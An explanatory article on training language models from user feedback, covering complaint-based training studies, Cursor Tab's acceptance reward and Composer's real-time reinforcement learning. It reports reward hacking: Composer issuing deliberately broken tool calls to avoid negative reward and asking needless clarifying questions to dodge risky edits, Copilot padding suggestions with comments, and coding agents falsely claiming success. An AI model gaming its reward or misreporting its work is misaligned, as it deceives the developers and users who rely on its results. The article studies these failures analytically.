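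Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already specific, and that learning to guess unspoken wishes makes a model follow clear instructions less closely. An example from a later study shows how this could happen. Someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the first request with a vegan recipe learns to assume a wish that most people who ask for pasta don't have.

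That study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), argues that complaints are useful despite their noise, but that the automated judges used in such research often fail to detect the benefit. In one experiment, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential step, in answers to 500 difficult questions. This gave 2,000 faulty answers, each with a simulated complaint explaining how to fix it. They also collected 1,000 real complaints, keeping only those that a language model judged would apply to anyone asking the same question. Fewer than half passed that filter, so many of the complaints in Liu and colleagues' training data may have been personal, like the vegan pasta example.

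Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each answer, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The table's last row covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other did not.

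| | Gemini, planted errors | Qwen, planted errors | Gemini, real complaints | Qwen, real complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed without the complaint | 86% | 49% | 70% | 26% |
| Fixed with the complaint | 96% | 81% | 89% | 53% |
| Judge chose the fixed answer | 55% | 81% | 34% | 54% |

The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for Qwen on the planted errors, 43% and 78%, but the gap is similar. The judge's failures are surprising because it almost always preferred the original answer when the planted error was the only difference. Revisions also change an answer's style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that the judge gives too much weight to polish. The judge was worse at judging problems that a similar model could not fix without help.

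The results on planted errors are good evidence that a correct complaint helps a model repair its answer. The results on real complaints are weaker evidence. A revision counted as a success if it addressed the complaint, so a model that had seen the complaint had also seen the standard for judging its revision. Following a mistaken complaint therefore still counted as a fix. A human annotator's decisions about which answers were fixed matched the automated ones well on planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but poorly on real complaints, at 0.24. The judge's low scores on real complaints depend on the same unreliable automated decisions.

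The study also involved no training. Liu and colleagues' models had to answer new questions without a complaint to guide them. Biased judging might explain some of the poor WildBench results, especially if GPT-4 missed improvements on harder questions. But GPT-4 used the same judging instructions for MT-Bench and found improvements there. Both studies' findings can hold, because a complaint may help a model fix one answer without helping it much with the next person's request.

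Two other teams did train models on complaints, and got better results on demanding tests. Wang and colleagues built preference pairs in which the rejected answer was the one a user had complained about. The preferred answer was a new one, written by the model being trained after it saw the complaint. Training with DPO on about 11,000 such cases raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 55.1 to 58.3. When the model being trained wrote both answers in each pair, the scores fell below their starting values.

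These gains show that training on complaints can help on the benchmark where Liu and colleagues found no benefit. However, the losing answers came from older versions of ChatGPT, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to avoid ChatGPT's style rather than the faults that users complained about.

To handle personal complaints, Jin and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, gave the model a summary of each user's preferences during training. A model can then learn to give the vegan recipe to a vegan user rather than to anyone who asks about pasta. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrite its own answers using the complaints, then trained it to favour the rewrites. An automated judge compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's originals for particular users and rated the model's better 52.0% of the time. The figure was 46.3% for a model trained on rewrites made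 without the complaints. On two standard benchmarks with no information about the user, the advantage was about one point or less.

Most of their gains also depended on filtering the data with Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model and one of WildReward's rivals. Training added 23.4 points on the user-specific test with the filter, but only 2.5 without it. The replies were therefore useful mainly alongside a reward model, though they might have been expected to replace one.

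### Learning from the words of a reply

Converting a reply to a number discards most of what the user wrote. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers, one correct but repetitive and the other concise but full of typos. Both might get a score of 0.8, though they need different changes.

Their alternative trains a model to write the kind of answer that would receive a given comment. During training, the comment appears before the request, and the model learns to produce the answer that earned it. Afterwards, a user can put a favourable comment there to get a good answer. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer is proportional to

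its probability under the starting model × the probability that it would receive that comment

Suppose the starting model writes answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the comment "clear and correct" would follow A 10% of the time and B 60% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.08 for A and 0.12 for B, so a model given that comment would write B 60% of the time. In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat strong methods that use numerical rewards. The method still depends on accurate comments, since an answer that often receives undeserved praise becomes more likely.

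Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, also do without grades. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word, or part of a word, in the answer it follows. The training signal for a word is

ln(its probability given the next message / its probability without it)

If an email began with "Hey" and the user then asked for a formal tone, the probability of "Hey" might drop from 20% to 5%. The signal would be the log of the ratio between the two, ln 0.25 or about −1.4, and training would make the word less likely in similar emails. If the user had instead asked for the product of 27 and 4, the probabilities would hardly change and the model would learn almost nothing, so most neutral replies need no separate label.

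The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on difficult prompts, mostly in mathematics and coding, rose from 14.0 to 15.5. With 14,000 random conversations instead, the win rate rose to 50.7%, but the score on difficult prompts fell to 13.4. The method can work with unfiltered replies, but it works better when the useful ones are selected first.

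It also has no built-in way to distinguish a fair complaint from a manipulative one. If a user objects to a justified refusal, the objection could make the words of the refusal less likely, much as the uncorrected labels did in WildReward. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the prompt include principles for interpreting feedback.

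## Accepted and rejected code at Cursor

When a programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggested edit, the response is easier to interpret as a label than a written reply. The company behind the code editor Cursor uses such responses directly as rewards to train its suggestion model, also called Tab. The model tries to predict the programmer's next edit after every keystroke and cursor movement, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains the training and describes no reward model like the one in standard RLHF, so a suggestion receives a reward only after a programmer has responded to it.

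### When a suggestion is worth showing

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model could not know what the programmer will do next. Tab therefore has to learn when to stay silent. In the simplified reward that Cursor published, the model receives

- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

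0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

At a 20% chance of acceptance, the expected reward is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the model should show nothing. At 40%, it is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. The two options are equal at 25%. For a different cut-off *t*, the rewards would be 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one.

Cursor gives 25% only as an example. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a cut-off from the programmer's time:

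(time to check the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting − time to edit it after accepting)

If a suggestion appears instantly, takes 5 seconds to check and 10 to edit, and the code would take 30 seconds to write, the cut-off is 5/(30 − 10), or 25%. For a function that takes 300 seconds to write, with 20 seconds of checking and 60 of editing, it is about 8%. The best cut-off therefore varies from one suggestion to the next. Mozannar and colleagues could not predict checking times well enough to use the formula directly. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

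### Learning from the latest version's suggestions

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method. The model acts somewhat randomly, and training makes each action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the reward.

Suppose the model shows a suggestion on 500 of 1,000 similar occasions. If programmers accept 20% of the suggestions, the total reward is 100 × 0.75 − 400 × 0.25 = −25, and training makes the model show suggestions less often on such occasions. If they accept 40%, the total is 200 × 0.75 − 300 × 0.25 = 75, and training makes the model show them more often. The model never has to output a probability of acceptance.

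This calculation estimates how to improve the version of the model that made the suggestions. After an update, the new version suggests different edits, and the old log contains no reactions to them. Engineers could reweight the old examples by how likely the new version is to produce them, much as search engineers weight clicks, but the weights become extreme as the versions diverge. Cursor instead releases the new version and collects users' reactions to its suggestions (on-policy data). One round took 1.5 to 2 hours when the company described the method.

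The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the old model had shown 1,000 suggestions and programmers had accepted 250, the new one would show 790 and they would accept about 253. Rejections would fall from 750 to about 537.

A perfect filter that hid 210 of the old model's rejected suggestions would raise the acceptance rate by 27%, so nearly all of Tab's gain could have come from learning when not to make a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues believe that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a filter in 2022 that skipped suggestions scoring below 15%. They preferred to change the model so that it could use what it had already learned about the code, but they published no comparison with a filter. In records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, Mozannar and colleagues found that their own filter could have hidden 25% of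 Copilot's suggestions. The programmers had rejected about 95% of those.

A higher acceptance rate can have other causes. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, report that a filter based on typing speed and similar behaviour cut requests by 35% and raised acceptance from 18.4% to 34.2%. Even if the filter had removed only unwanted suggestions, the rate would have risen only to 28.3% (18.4 / 0.65), so something else must have changed between the two periods, which is plausible with only nine active users.

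### What acceptance measures

Programmers seldom reject a suggestion explicitly, so engineers have to decide when to count one as rejected. Al Awad and colleagues did so after 30 seconds of inactivity. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of Cursor's approach, does so after 10 seconds, and also counts any other edit as a rejection. Under either rule, a programmer who learns a function's name from a suggestion and then types the line themselves is counted as rejecting the suggestion.

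Acceptance also depends partly on the programmer, as a film's rating depends partly on how generous the rater is. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers look back at their sessions and label what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or reading documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%, but an editor's logs don't contain them. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with high past acceptance rates.

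Rewarding acceptance can also favour fragments. Suppose a model can write a five-line function, and each line has an independent 90% chance of being right. A programmer who accepts only correct code will accept the first line 90% of the time and the whole function 59% of the time. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the model gets an average of 0.65 for suggesting the first line and 0.34 for suggesting the whole function, and after the first line it can get more reward by suggesting the second.

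Mozannar and colleagues tested this with a model trained to predict acceptance. They gave it the start of each of 164 correct solutions and had it score continuations of every length. When the start included at least one line of code, the highest-scoring continuation lay in the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single *token*, a word or part of a word. The model was trained on Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short.

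GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025) reports the same problem in practice. Copilot's developers first aimed for the highest acceptance rate, but found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. They began to count the characters that programmers accepted and kept. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then padded its suggestions with comments, so the developers added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

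### Kept edits and complaints at Composer

Composer is Cursor's *agent*, a model that carries out a request by reading files, editing them and running commands. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they turned the responses of real users into rewards.

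Cursor has not published the formula, but has described how it measures these responses. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, 2026) describes a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. A language model also reads the user's next message to judge whether the user was satisfied. Pasting in an error report counts as a sign of failure. Moving on to the next feature counts as a strong sign of success, whereas Peng and colleagues had treated a bare "Okay, next question" as neutral.

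A simple reward could add a point when an edit survives and subtract one when the user complains. Heule and Katz describe using these measures to compare versions of the software, so the training reward may differ. If it does use the language model's readings, a learned model interprets the user's feedback before it becomes Composer's reward, a step that Tab apparently lacks.

Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it, and releases it if it has not become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Training on an older model's data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The rewards are also noisy, so training needs large batches.

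In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Cursor gave no margins of error, and the faster responses alone may have prevented some complaints. The test also shared a weakness with ChatGPT's test in April 2025, because Cursor judged the model by much the same kinds of user reaction that it had rewarded in training.

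### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Composer issues a *tool call*, an instruction in a fixed format, to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding. An honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. Examples with broken calls are discarded, so they have no effect on training, as if they had earned 0. Training therefore makes honest attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of the model's options add up to 1, broken calls become more likely.

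Discarding the examples labelled broken calls as better than a probable failure, though it may have looked like ordinary data cleaning. Tab's reward deliberately gives 0 for silence, because silence is the right choice when a suggestion would probably be unwelcome, but a broken call is never the right choice. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, as a failed attempt does, attempting the task is the better option.

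The second hack was harder to label because part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so code it did not write could not be penalised. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Like Meta's chatbot with its farewells, it could influence which label it would get. Without a change to the reward, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, though it has not said how.

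Asking a question is right when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor could not treat every question as a failure. One possible fix is a small penalty for asking. If a kept edit scores 1, an undone edit −1 and a question 0, asking has a higher expected reward than any edit with less than a 50% chance of being kept. A penalty of 0.1 per question lowers that threshold to 45%. A fuller reward would also credit the question with any improvement in the edit that followed the user's answer.

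A coding agent that asks too few questions can be as bad as one that asks too many. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users objected to its work after roughly 46% of prompts.

### Whether users notice the faults

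Jackson, Trapani and colleagues acknowledge that training on a live product gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it is harder for the hacking to go unchallenged. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, gave another reason to prefer real users. He said that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake, and tries tricks there to get a better reward.

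The two published hacks only partly support this argument. Both raised the reward, so the reward did not expose them. Cursor detected that Composer was asking too many questions by tracking how often it edited code, which engineers can also do in a simulation. Users contribute most when a fault gets in their way. They complain quickly if a program crashes, and Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit. But they may not notice a security hole for months, and one month is long enough for more than 140 five-hour training cycles.

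Baumann and colleagues provide some independent evidence on whether the code developers keep is good. They compared sessions by who had written the code that developers committed, meaning saved to the project's history. They also ran a security vulnerability scanner before and after each commit.

| Author of the committed code | Share of the agent's code that survived | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
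|---|---|---|
| Human only | – | 0.12 |
| Human and agent | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Developers kept the largest share of agent code in the kind of session that introduced vulnerabilities at the highest rate. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival rate may reflect either better code or less scrutiny. A reward for kept edits can't distinguish the two. The comparison is between kinds of session, which may involve different projects, so it doesn't show that the kept lines were less secure than the discarded ones. Scanning the discarded code as well would test that directly. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, so the figures are weak evidence about Composer.

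Controlled experiments on security have had mixed results. The review *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant often wrote less secure code and were more overconfident. Overconfident programmers would tend to accept flawed suggestions and leave them in place, so those suggestions would become positive examples for a model trained on acceptance.

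Developers' complaints also miss some faults. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected. In about 23% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming a success it had not achieved. The overall rate of objections fell over time, but the share involving false reports grew. These counts leave out false reports that developers believed and faults they fixed without comment, though a measure of kept edits could detect those fixes.

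Some damage to code appears only over months, so feedback within an hour would miss it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The adopters added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code, but complexity was still about 9% higher after allowing for project size and pace of development. The projects adopted Cursor by March 2025, before the company described either training method, so the study doesn't evaluate those methods.

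If the reward included a complexity measure, models could learn to split code into artificially small functions to improve their score. Flaws that users accept may also spread. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that if agents imitate the insecure code they find in a project, they can reproduce its vulnerabilities in new code.

### Longer tasks and the move to SpaceX

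Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to work for hours in the background, with users returning only occasionally. Feedback would be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result instead of one edit. It would also be harder to tell which of the agent's many actions led to the reward.

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, learned partly from written feedback on single turns. Training moves the model towards a new set of probabilities on that turn only. Cursor used this method to adjust behaviour such as coding style and communication. It also trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so simulated work remained central despite the case for learning from real users.

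Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had acquired it. Grok 4.6, released the same week, was an early result of their joint work. According to xAI, which trades as SpaceXAI, the model was trained further on anonymised data from Cursor users' work. Cursor also says that other models filtered out problematic records before one stage of training, and that reinforcement learning followed on tasks ranging from web development to computer-aided design.
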